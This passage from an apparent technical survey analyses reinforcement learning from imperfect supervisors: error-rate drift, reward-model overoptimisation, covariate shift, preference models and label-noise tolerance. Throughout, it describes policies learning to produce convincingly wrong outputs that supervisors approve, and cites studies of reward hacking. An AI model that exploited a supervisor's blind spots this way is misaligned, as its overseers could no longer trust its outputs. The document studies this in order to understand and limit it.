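\frac{d\,\text{FPR}}{d\lambda}&=\mathrm{Var}_\lambda(a\mid\text{wrong})\\
\frac{d\,\text{FNR}}{d\lambda}&=-\mathrm{Var}_\lambda(a\mid\text{correct})\\
\frac{dp}{d\lambda}&=p(1-p)\,J
\end{aligned}$$

A variance is never negative, so in this model the FPR can only rise and the FNR can only fall. The FPR stays constant only if $a(y)$ is the same for every wrong output the policy can write, which is the class-conditional assumption in Natarajan's and Patrini's work. On a fixed dataset, an average rate can still describe a supervisor whose errors vary from input to input, even if corrections based on it are imperfect, but that average becomes outdated once the policy changes.

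The last equation shows why the drift matters. Accuracy improves as long as $J$ is positive, but $J$ changes at a rate of $\mathrm{Var}_\lambda(a\mid\text{correct})-\mathrm{Var}_\lambda(a\mid\text{wrong})$. If approval varies more among wrong outputs than among correct ones, $J$ falls. If $J$ drops below zero, further training makes the policy less accurate.

### A worked example

Suppose the outputs to some prompt fall into three groups. Half are correct, and the supervisor approves 90% of them. Another 49% are plainly wrong, and the supervisor approves 10% of them. The remaining 1% are convincingly wrong, and the supervisor always approves them. The FPR starts at $(0.49\times0.1+0.01\times1)/0.5=11.8\%$, the FNR is 10%, and $J$ is 0.78.

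An audit at this stage would not look alarming. Out of 1,000 outputs, the supervisor would wrongly approve 59, and 49 of those would be plainly wrong answers approved by chance.

Tilting the policy multiplies the three shares by $e^{0.9\lambda}$, $e^{0.1\lambda}$ and $e^{\lambda}$ before rescaling, so accuracy is

$$p(\lambda)=\frac{1}{1+0.98\,e^{-0.8\lambda}+0.02\,e^{0.1\lambda}}$$

The middle term of the denominator comes from the plainly wrong outputs and shrinks quickly, while the last term comes from the convincingly wrong ones and grows slowly. The right-hand column of the table is for a supervisor with the same initial rates but random false positives, so every wrong output has an 11.8% chance of approval.

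| $\lambda$ | Correct | Plainly wrong | Convincingly wrong | Approved | FPR | $J$ | Correct, if false positives are random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 51% | 12% | 0.78 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 81.8% | 16.2% | 2.0% | 77% | 20% | 0.70 | 82.7% |
| 4 | 93.5% | 3.7% | 2.8% | 87% | 48% | 0.42 | 95.8% |
| 6.6 | 95.8% | 0.5% | 3.7% | 90% | 90% | 0.00 | 99.4% |
| 20 | 87.1% | 0.0% | 12.9% | 91% | 100% | −0.10 | 100.0% |
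| 40 | 47.8% | 0.0% | 52.2% | 95% | 100% | −0.10 | 100.0% |

At first the two supervisors produce similar results. By $\lambda=4$ the FPR has quadrupled, but accuracy is only about two points behind. Most of that rise in the FPR comes from the plainly wrong outputs disappearing, which leaves the convincing ones as a larger share of a much smaller number of mistakes. Accuracy peaks at about 95.8% at $\lambda=6.6$, where the supervisor approves wrong outputs as often as correct ones, so $J$ is zero. Beyond that point, convincingly wrong outputs displace correct ones, because the supervisor approves 100% of them but only 90% of correct outputs. The approval rate keeps rising, from 90% at the peak to 95% at $\lambda=40$, when more than half of the outputs are wrong.

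Starting with fewer convincing errors delays the decline in accuracy but doesn't prevent it. If they start at 0.1% of outputs instead of 1%, with plainly wrong outputs making up the difference, accuracy peaks at 99.4% but still falls below one half, at a $\lambda$ of about 62 instead of 39.

As the penalty vanishes, the tilted policy concentrates on the outputs with the highest approval probability, so its final accuracy is the starting policy's accuracy on those outputs. In the example, only convincingly wrong outputs have an $a(y)$ of 1, so accuracy tends to zero. Another supervisor could have the same initial FPR and FNR but always approve or always reject any given output. Of 1,000 initial outputs, it would approve 450 correct ones and 59 wrong ones, and accuracy would level off at 450/509, or 88%. Three supervisors with identical error rates on the starting policy's outputs can therefore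 lead to final accuracies of 100%, 88% and zero.

### What the tilted model leaves out

Real training need not follow the tilted form used in the example. In the formula, an output gains probability according to its approval rate, however rare it is, but an actual algorithm learns from a limited number of samples. If 1% of outputs are convincingly wrong, a group of eight samples contains none of them 92% of the time, and the algorithm can't reinforce an output it hasn't sampled. A neural network also can't adjust each output separately, because an update that makes one answer more likely affects similar answers too.

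These differences can benefit the policy. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that approved any answer containing a chosen phrase. When the phrase was initially rare and was associated with worse-than-average answers, it tended to become rarer, although the tilted formula predicts that it would become more common. But when the verifier instead accepted answers that were close to the right number, the FPR rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps, roughly in line with the derivation.

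Results are also mixed for less artificial supervisors. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a weak medical judge was at first wrong about 39% of the criteria it newly credited, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points during training. By contrast, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) found that the gap between one judge's reward and the truth stayed flat while the policy changed. A policy can exploit a supervisor's systematic errors, but training may not lead it to discover them.

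### Better policies make less obvious mistakes

A policy's mistakes can become harder to catch even if nobody trains it to please the supervisor. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions without seeing the reference answers. When judging mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B approved 32% of the incorrect solutions by the weaker Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had gotten wrong at least once, so the difference doesn't simply reflect stronger models failing on harder problems.

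Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the form of the mistakes. Weak models contradict themselves or make other surface errors. A strong model that overlooks a case early on tends to reason consistently from there, producing a well-organised solution with a wrong answer. When they used a second model to look for surface errors, it found fewer in the work of more capable solvers. They did not train a solver against the judge, so this is evidence about differences between models, and a single policy might not change in the same way as it improves. If it does, the FPR will rise for this reason and also because training favours outputs that the judge approves.

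The derivation above was for a single prompt. With many prompts, the average error rates can also change when the mix of prompts behind the correct and wrong outputs changes. Gupta and Joshi, citing Zhou and colleagues, report that judges rejected 0.6% of correct answers in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest. If nine in ten of a policy's correct answers are to the easiest problems and the rest are to the hardest, the FNR is about 5%. If the policy then learns to solve hard problems until half its correct answers come from each group, the same judge's FNR rises to about 25%.

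The judges often worked out their own solution and compared it with the one they were given. Their own solution was wrong more often on hard problems, where Zhou and colleagues found such a mistake in 39.1% of the judges' wrongful rejections.

### When the labels come from the policy itself

In all the cases so far, the supervisor's acceptance function stayed fixed. Refitting a reward model between rounds explicitly changes this function. The function can also change while the labelling procedure stays exactly the same, if that procedure relies on the policy.

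Process reward models, for example, score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer, and training them takes labels for individual steps. Human labeling is slow and expensive, so researchers often use Monte Carlo estimation, in which a model continues the solution several times from a given step and a checker compares the final answers with the reference answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu et al., 2026) describes two versions. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The hard label counts the step as correct if at least one continuation does.

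The label on a step depends on which model continues from it, even though the step's correctness doesn't. In one example that Xie and colleagues examine, the problem is to find the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. The solution factorises 10,101 into 3, 7 and 481 and treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. A weak model would probably continue from there and answer 484. A stronger one might correct the mistake and reach the right answer, 40, in which case the wrong step would be labelled "correct". Conversely, a correct step is labelled "incorrect" when the model fails later on.

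If a model reaches the right answer from a given step with probability $q$, the hard label with eight continuations is "correct" with probability

$$1-(1-q)^8$$

Suppose that training raises the policy's chance of recovering from a particular wrong step from 5% to 30%. The probability that the step gets the wrong label then rises from 34% to 94%. If the policy's success rate from a correct step rises from 10% to 50%, the probability of a wrong label falls from 43% to 0.4%. In each case, the step, the reference answer and the rule for turning continuations into labels stay the same.

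In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) found both patterns across 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first error. Models placed the error too early mostly on questions they seldom answered correctly themselves. A more capable model from the Qwen family placed errors too late mostly on questions it usually got right, where it could repair a bad step. Ding and colleagues partly correct for this by dividing the soft label by the model's success rate on the whole question. If the model succeeds on a question 50% of the time, a step from which it succeeds 40% of the time gets a score of 0.8.

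More capable models don't necessarily give better labels. Xie and colleagues compared hard labels from seven models with human judgements of the same kind of step, and between 61% and 67% of the labels were right. A model with 32 billion parameters did slightly worse than one with 1.5 billion. The researchers improved the labels by using another model to find continuations that succeeded only by revising the step, and counting those as failures. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) acknowledges that the noise differs from step to step, but its theoretical analysis assumes a constant flip rate to obtain an explicit formula.

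The dependence is stronger still when the policy supplies the reference answer. In majority voting, the policy answers a question many times, and the procedure approves the outputs that match the most common answer. Suppose that 41% of a policy's answers are correct, 39% share one particular mistake, and the rest are scattered. With enough samples, the procedure approves every correct answer and no wrong ones, so $J$ is 1. If instead 39% are correct and 41% share the mistake, the procedure rejects every correct answer and approves 41 of every 61 wrong ones, an FPR of 67%. A change of two percentage points in each share has moved $J$ from 1 to −0.67.

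Early in training, most rewards can be correct even when the majority answer is usually wrong, because most wrong answers don't match the majority and are still marked wrong. In a run Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the individual rewards were. Training makes the policy more uniform, so more of its wrong answers match the majority and are rewarded. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that rewards built from a model's own agreement or confidence sharpen the preferences it already has, which helps only where those preferences are right. Performance rose and then fell with every such method they tested. In one majority-vote run, the accuracy of the rewards dropped from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising.

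## Does a reward model fitted to earlier outputs stay accurate on later ones?

The supervisor in the worked example judged every one of the policy's outputs. In RLHF, this is usually done by a reward model that was trained on labels for an earlier policy's outputs. The reward model can therefore be wrong about later outputs even if every label was right.

### What a generalisation bound covers

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a fitted model can do on new examples than the best model of its kind. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove a standard one for reward models. Let $\pi_1$ be the policy whose outputs people labelled, and let $\mathcal L_{\pi_1}(\theta)$ be the average penalty, on pairs of its outputs, of a reward model with parameters $\theta$. Write $\hat\theta$ for the parameters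 fitted to $N$ labelled pairs and $\theta^\circ$ for the best possible parameters on $\pi_1$'s outputs. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal L_{\pi_1}(\hat\theta)-\mathcal L_{\pi_1}(\theta^\circ)\le 4\,\mathfrak R_N+C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

where $C$ is the largest possible penalty and $\mathfrak R_N$ measures how easily this kind of model can fit random labels. Both terms on the right shrink as $N$ grows. But both penalties on the left are averages over $\pi_1$'s outputs, because the proof compares a sample with the distribution it came from.

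To say anything about the current policy $\pi$, we need the density ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_1(y)$, which is how much more likely an output is under $\pi$ than under $\pi_1$. If $W$ is its largest value and $e(y)\ge 0$ is the reward model's error on output $y$, then

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[e]=\sum_y \pi_1(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_1(y)}\,e(y)\;\le\; W\,\mathbb E_{\pi_1}[e]$$

Suppose a reward model in the worked example misjudges only the convincingly wrong outputs, which make up 1% of the starting policy's outputs. At $\lambda=40$ they make up 52.2%, so their density ratio is 52.2. The error rate has therefore risen from 1% to 52.2%, the most the bound allows. A test on fresh outputs from the starting policy would still show 99% accuracy.

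### Reweighting the old labels

Covariate shift occurs when the mix of inputs changes but the labelling rule for any given input does not. Ackermann and colleagues treat RLHF as a case of it. As the number of labels grows, $\hat\theta$ approaches $\theta^\circ$, the best fit to $\pi_1$'s outputs. After training produces a new policy $\pi_i$, the next update needs $\theta^*$, the best fit to that policy's outputs. If some setting of the parameters reproduces the true human reward, that setting is best for both policies. Otherwise, no setting fits all outputs exactly, and the best fit depends on which outputs are common.

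Suppose that readers prefer longer summaries up to 60 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can only award a fixed number of points per word. If the starting policy writes summaries of 20 to 40 words, the best fit awards a positive number of points per word, and more labels on such summaries only make that number more precise. The policy then learns to write 100-word summaries, but the best fit to summaries around that length would award a negative number.

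Ackermann and colleagues show that after the first policy update, the usual reward-model estimate is generally inconsistent, meaning that it settles on the wrong value even with unlimited data. They show that this makes the policy's own updates inconsistent too. Training may therefore miss the best policy however many labels it has.

Their remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies the penalty on each labelled pair by

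$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

where $y_w$ is the output that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the other one. Pairs that the current policy would be likely to write count for more. This takes no new labels, only the probabilities that the two policies give to the old outputs. If no weight exceeds $W$, the fitted parameters $\tilde\theta$ satisfy, again with probability at least $1-\delta$,

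$$\mathcal L_{\pi_i}(\tilde\theta)-\mathcal L_{\pi_i}(\theta^*)\le 4W\,\mathfrak R_N+W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

The penalties on the left are now averages over the current policy's outputs. The right-hand side still goes to zero, but $W$ multiplies both of its terms. These terms typically shrink like $1/\sqrt N$, so the same guarantee requires about $W^2$ times as many labels.

$W$ can be very large for text. If the current policy makes each token (a word or piece of a word) 1.05 times as likely as the original did, a 200-token output has a density ratio of $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. A pair of such outputs has a weight of about 300 million. Weights average 1 over pairs from $\pi_1$, so at most about one pair in 300 million can have a weight that large. A dataset of a few hundred thousand pairs will almost certainly contain none, and weighting can't make up for missing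 examples.

In the experiments, a large reward model replaced human labellers. It labelled about 278,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the one it scored higher as better, and later evaluated the trained policies. The corrected method refitted the reward model trained on these labels, using weights, after every 100,000 training samples. The table gives the share of outputs that the large reward model rated above a reference answer. The policies were trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, except for the largest, which was trained with a related algorithm, GRPO.

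| Task and model | DPO | PPO or GRPO | Corrected, 2 rounds | Corrected, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

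The gains are large for summaries and small for chat. With GPT-4.1 nano as the stand-in, the method also raised the win rate on summaries from 57.0% to 70.4%.

It is doubtful, though, that the weights produced these gains. To keep them from varying too much, Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns 300 million into 1.02. Stronger weighting had no consistent effect. Powers of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 74.3% for 0.001. The method also penalises distance from the most recent policy instead of the original one. In a separate comparison with one run per method, PPO scored 59.6%, PPO with only the new penalty 67.5%, and the full method 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. Since repeated runs of the main experiment varied by two or three points, the new penalty could account for nearly all of the two-round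 gain. Ackermann and colleagues used the unmodified weights only in a two-dimensional toy problem, where ordinary PPO stalled and the corrected version came close to the best policy in three rounds.

Even exact weights would not correct wrong labels. The labeller's preference for a given pair cancels out of the formula for $w$ only if it is the same under both policies. In the worked example, larger weights on the outputs that are wrong but convincing would only fit the reward model more closely to the supervisor's approval of them.

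### A small average error can allow a large loss

Ackermann and colleagues cite a proof by Fluri and colleagues that, under distribution shift, a reward model with low training error can still lead to a policy with high regret, meaning that the policy does much worse than the best achievable result.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give a small example. A good output has a true reward of 0 and bad outputs have a true reward of −1, but the reward model scores the good output 0 and the bad ones $\gamma>0$. The starting policy writes a bad output with probability $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=1\%$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the mean squared error on the starting policy's outputs is $0.01\times1.5^2=0.0225$. Optimising the policy under the penalty from the previous section gives bad outputs a probability of

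$$\frac{0.01\,e^{0.5\lambda}}{0.99+0.01\,e^{0.5\lambda}}$$

This reaches one half at $\lambda=9.2$ and 99.6% at $\lambda=20$.

They also prove a bound on the regret. Let $J$ be the true reward minus the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, $\pi_r$ the policy that is best under the true reward $r$, and $\pi_{\hat r}$ the policy that is best under the learned reward $\hat r$. If the labelled outputs come from a distribution $\rho$, then

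$$J(\pi_r)-J(\pi_{\hat r})\le\frac{\lambda}{2}\,W\,\mathrm{Var}_\rho(r-\hat r)$$

Here $W$ is the largest density ratio, relative to $\rho$, of any policy that is best under some blend of the two rewards. With labels on the starting policy's outputs and $\lambda=20$, the variance is only 0.022 but $W$ is almost 100. The bound is loose, at 22 compared with an actual regret of 1.2, but it shows why making the bad outputs rarer gives little protection. Halving $\varepsilon$ roughly halves the variance, but with enough optimisation it also doubles $W$.

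A low enough error guarantees low regret if the labelled distribution gives every output some minimum probability $m$. An average absolute error of $\bar e$ then means an error of at most $\bar e/m$ on any single output, so choosing the output with the highest score gives a regret of at most $2\bar e/m$. But how low the error must be depends on $m$, and for any fixed error above zero there are distributions under which regret is high. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{940}$ possible outputs of 200 tokens, so $m$ is far too small for the guarantee to be useful.

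*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) has a similar example with sequences of actions. A learned model predicts the average reward correctly after every sequence except one, whose probability falls exponentially with its length. The model predicts 3/4 after that sequence, but the true value is 1/4. Every other sequence gives 1/2, so a planner that maximizes predicted reward will choose the sequence with the wrong prediction.

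### How proxy and true reward part

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect systematically for language models. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs with it and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the true reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising, which they call overoptimisation.

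With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gain in true reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

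None of the labels in this experiment was wrong, since each one favoured the output with the higher gold-model score. Overoptimisation therefore doesn't require label noise. The proxies' errors also can't have been simple random noise around the true reward. If the reward and the noise are independent and both follow a bell curve, selecting for a high proxy score makes the true reward rise more slowly than the proxy score, but never makes it fall.

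Larger proxy reward models and more labels raised the true reward, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy as a smaller one's. A KL penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

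They found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues supplied one in 2026, with the best gain growing roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$ for $M$ comparisons. Their theory adds a limit on the gain $\Delta$ for any method that moves a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the starting policy:

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The sensible distance to move therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels, and moving further adds risk without raising the limit. If $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second term's limit by just 37%. The theory treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so a label on one response reveals nothing about any response outside the comparisons. Real reward models do generalise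 to new responses, which is also where they go wrong.

Aouad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues that found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. Sometimes the true reward never rises at all. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, so stopping early would not have helped.

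### When shift alone does no lasting harm

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a result that points the other way. Suppose that the class of models contains the true labelling rule. Under some regularity conditions, ordinary unweighted fitting on the old inputs then has an error on the new inputs of order

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal I_T\,\mathcal I_S^{-1}\big)}{n}$$

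No other method can do better by more than a constant factor. $\mathcal I_S$ and $\mathcal I_T$ are the Fisher information of the old and new inputs, which measures how precisely labels on those inputs determine the model's parameters.

A density-ratio bound can be much looser than one based on Fisher information. Suppose an output's score is an unknown multiple of one feature $x$, plus noise. In the labelled outputs, $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and in later outputs the mean shifts to 10. The Fisher information is proportional to the average of $x^2$, which is 1 for the old outputs and 101 for the new ones. The later error is therefore about 101 times the earlier one, but it still shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The density ratio is $e^{10x-50}$, which has no upper limit, so a bound based on $W$ gives no guarantee.

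To stay accurate on later outputs, a reward model needs labelled outputs that vary in every feature that matters later, a condition similar to the coverage Chowdhury and colleagues assume for robust DPO. Coverage can also get worse during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a case where the starting policy covers the best answer well, but training has to pass through a policy whose coverage is exponentially worse, even as the expected reward keeps rising.

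Researchers disagree about whether real reward models can represent the true labelling rule. Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models come close, while Ackermann and colleagues assume that human preferences generally fall outside what the models can represent. If the models can't represent the rule, Ge and colleagues find that unweighted fitting is no longer the best choice, and that weighting is optimal in some worst cases where the density ratio is bounded.

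In any case, the reward model learns the supervisor's rule. If it perfectly learned the rule used by the supervisor in the worked example, it would approve every convincingly wrong output, and accuracy would fall just as it did in the previous section.

Assuming that similar outputs deserve similar scores is another way to avoid density ratios. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, use this assumption to bound the error on new outputs by the error on old ones plus a term proportional to the distance between the two distributions. The distance measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it stays finite even if they have no outputs in common. The bound is useful only where the assumption holds, which it does not for a proof and a near-copy with one wrong sign. Wu and Choudhury trained a reward model to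 form similar internal representations of labelled and unlabelled material. In the test most similar to a policy whose outputs grow longer, the labelled material was short argument fragments and the unlabelled material was whole student essays. This training raised the model's rank correlation with the essays' true scores from 0.51 to 0.56, but a model trained on essay scores reached 0.86.

### Do pairwise preference models depend less on the policy?

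A preference model takes two outputs and predicts which one people will prefer, without scoring either separately. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) argue in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that such a model depends much less than a reward model on the policy that wrote its training data. The probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ does not depend on how the pair was chosen, whereas a Bradley–Terry score summarises how an output fares against all the others in the data. Munos and colleagues prove that if no set of scores can reproduce people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on how common each output is.

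Circular preferences show the effect. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. If all three are equally common, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are equal. If B makes up 80% of the outputs and A and C 10% each, A scores well because it usually beats B, and C scores badly because it usually loses to B. The fitted scores then predict that people prefer A to C 72% of the time, but the true figure is 33%. A preference model with enough data would learn the 33% under either mix.

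Preference models do have an advantage here, but only in some cases. If preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model's best scores don't depend on the mix either. The argument for preference models also assumes a model that can represent every preference exactly, and it covers only pairs that can occur in the data. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence returns when the model or the data is limited. A preference model that has never seen 100-word summaries has to extrapolate, just as a reward model does. The paper's summarisation experiments compared trained policies and did not measure how accurate either kind of model stays when the policy changes, so they don't test the paper's general expectation.

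### Accuracy on which outputs?

Benchmarks usually report how often a reward model picks the better of two outputs from a fixed collection. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this accuracy carries over to a policy's own outputs. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs from the starting policy and pairs from UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, and used another reward model's scores as the true rewards.

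| Share of training prompts with pairs from the policy | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the policy's outputs | 66.0% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 61.6% | 58.7% |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs | 63.0% | 73.2% | 75.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| Variance of scores on the policy's outputs | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

The best reward model on the dataset was the worst on the policy's outputs, and vice versa.

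Even on the right outputs, accuracy alone doesn't predict how well a reward model works for training. It measures only whether the better output gets the higher score, but training also depends on how far apart the scores are. In the tilted model of the previous section, the true reward grows at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy reward. That covariance is the correlation between the two rewards multiplied by the standard deviation of each, so progress is slow if a proxy ranks outputs perfectly but gives them nearly equal scores. Razin and colleagues prove a similar result for gradient-based training, where the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of the proxy reward to the power $-1/3$.

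To test this, they compressed the differences between the true rewards without changing their order. The resulting reward model was 100% accurate, but it raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The comparison covered only a few reward models, including the one designed to be accurate but slow, so the negative correlations may not hold elsewhere.

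Accuracy matters more as training goes on. In the first few passes, training on some proxies raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. Among four publicly available reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but the model was too inaccurate to raise the true reward as much. Which of the four worked best depended on the starting policy. All of these accuracy figures describe the policy before training, so they don't show how accurate a reward model remains on the outputs the policy writes after training on it.

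## Does label noise only slow learning when the model can learn to produce the errors?

In the classical theorems, random label errors make a learner need more data but don't change which rule is best. Rad and colleagues derive a similar result for a policy trained on its own outputs. If the supervisor's error rates are constant and Youden's J is above zero, noise changes how fast the policy improves but not where it ends up. Many real supervisors don't have constant error rates, because the policy can learn to produce the outputs they misjudge.

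### Constant error rates

Rad and colleagues analyse GRPO, the algorithm from the first section that scores each output relative to a group of outputs to the same prompt. They treat the possible outputs as a few competing approaches, some correct and some wrong. The supervisor approves correct outputs more often than wrong ones by a margin of $J$, and GRPO divides the scores by their standard deviation $\sigma$, so correct outputs score higher by $J/\sigma$ on average. If $b$ is the share of wrong outputs and $\eta$ the learning rate, then with one correct and one wrong approach

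$$\frac{db}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where $q$ is the overall approval rate. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. If $J$ is positive, $b$ falls towards zero, and if $J$ is negative, $b$ rises towards one. At $J=0$ training has no systematic effect. With more approaches the speed also depends on how evenly the policy spreads its probability among them, but the direction doesn't. The policy can't improve on a prompt that it never answers correctly, because there is no correct output to reinforce.

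Rad and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a supervisor with a $J$ of 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one, but their equation implies a larger slowdown late in training. The invented supervisor from the first section, with an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10%, would take about 2.6 times as long as a perfect one to reduce wrong outputs from 50% to 1%, and about 22 times as long to reduce them to 0.01%. With a perfect supervisor, $\sigma$ shrinks as mistakes become rare, so each remaining mistake counts for more. With false negatives, the rewards still vary when nearly every output is correct, so $\sigma$ stays larger and this amplification disappears.

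To test the theory, they trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python programming problems. They treated the results of software tests as the truth and reversed them at random at chosen rates. The starting model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems at the first attempt. These are the averages over five runs after 1,410 training steps:

| J | FPR | FNR | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
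| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change of direction at zero is clear. The two runs with a $J$ of 0.3 also differ, and Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Their equation suggests that this depends on the stage of training. At an accuracy of 12.8%, learning should be about 2.3 times as fast with the supervisor that makes only false negatives, because approvals are rare and dividing by a small standard deviation gives each one more weight. Once more than half of the outputs were correct, learning would be faster with the supervisor that makes only false positives.

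None of the noisy runs had caught up with the clean one when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether they would have. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests whether more computation closes such a gap, using grade-school mathematics problems and models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The gap in accuracy persisted even when the policy generated many more outputs per prompt.

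The theorem also assumes that nothing holds the policy near its starting point, but many training runs include a KL penalty that does. In the tilted model from the third section, a perfect supervisor multiplies the odds of a correct output by $e^{\lambda}$, while one with random errors multiplies them by $e^{\lambda J}$. At $\lambda=4$, a policy that starts at 50% accuracy reaches 98.2% with a perfect supervisor and 95.8% with a supervisor whose $J$ is 0.78. Training longer at the same $\lambda$ changes neither figure. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for GRPO with a KL penalty. When $J$ is positive, noise leaves the final accuracy strictly below what perfect rewards would give, but still above the starting accuracy.

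### How much random noise do real runs tolerate?

Policies can learn from very noisy rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. When they reversed the rewards on 50% of questions, where $J$ is zero, the model failed to learn. Plesner and colleagues (2026) reversed the rewards for up to 15% of the groups of outputs, and performance fell by less than two points.

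Rad and colleagues' equation applies to a single prompt. If all the rewards on a question are reversed, $J$ for that question is −1, so the policy should get worse at it. Lv's policy still improved overall, which suggests that what it learned from the other 60% of questions carried over.

Tolerance for label noise varies, however. In Lv's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, even though the average $J$ is still 0.4 at that level. In Plesner's, reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, more than reversing all the rewards in 15% of groups did.

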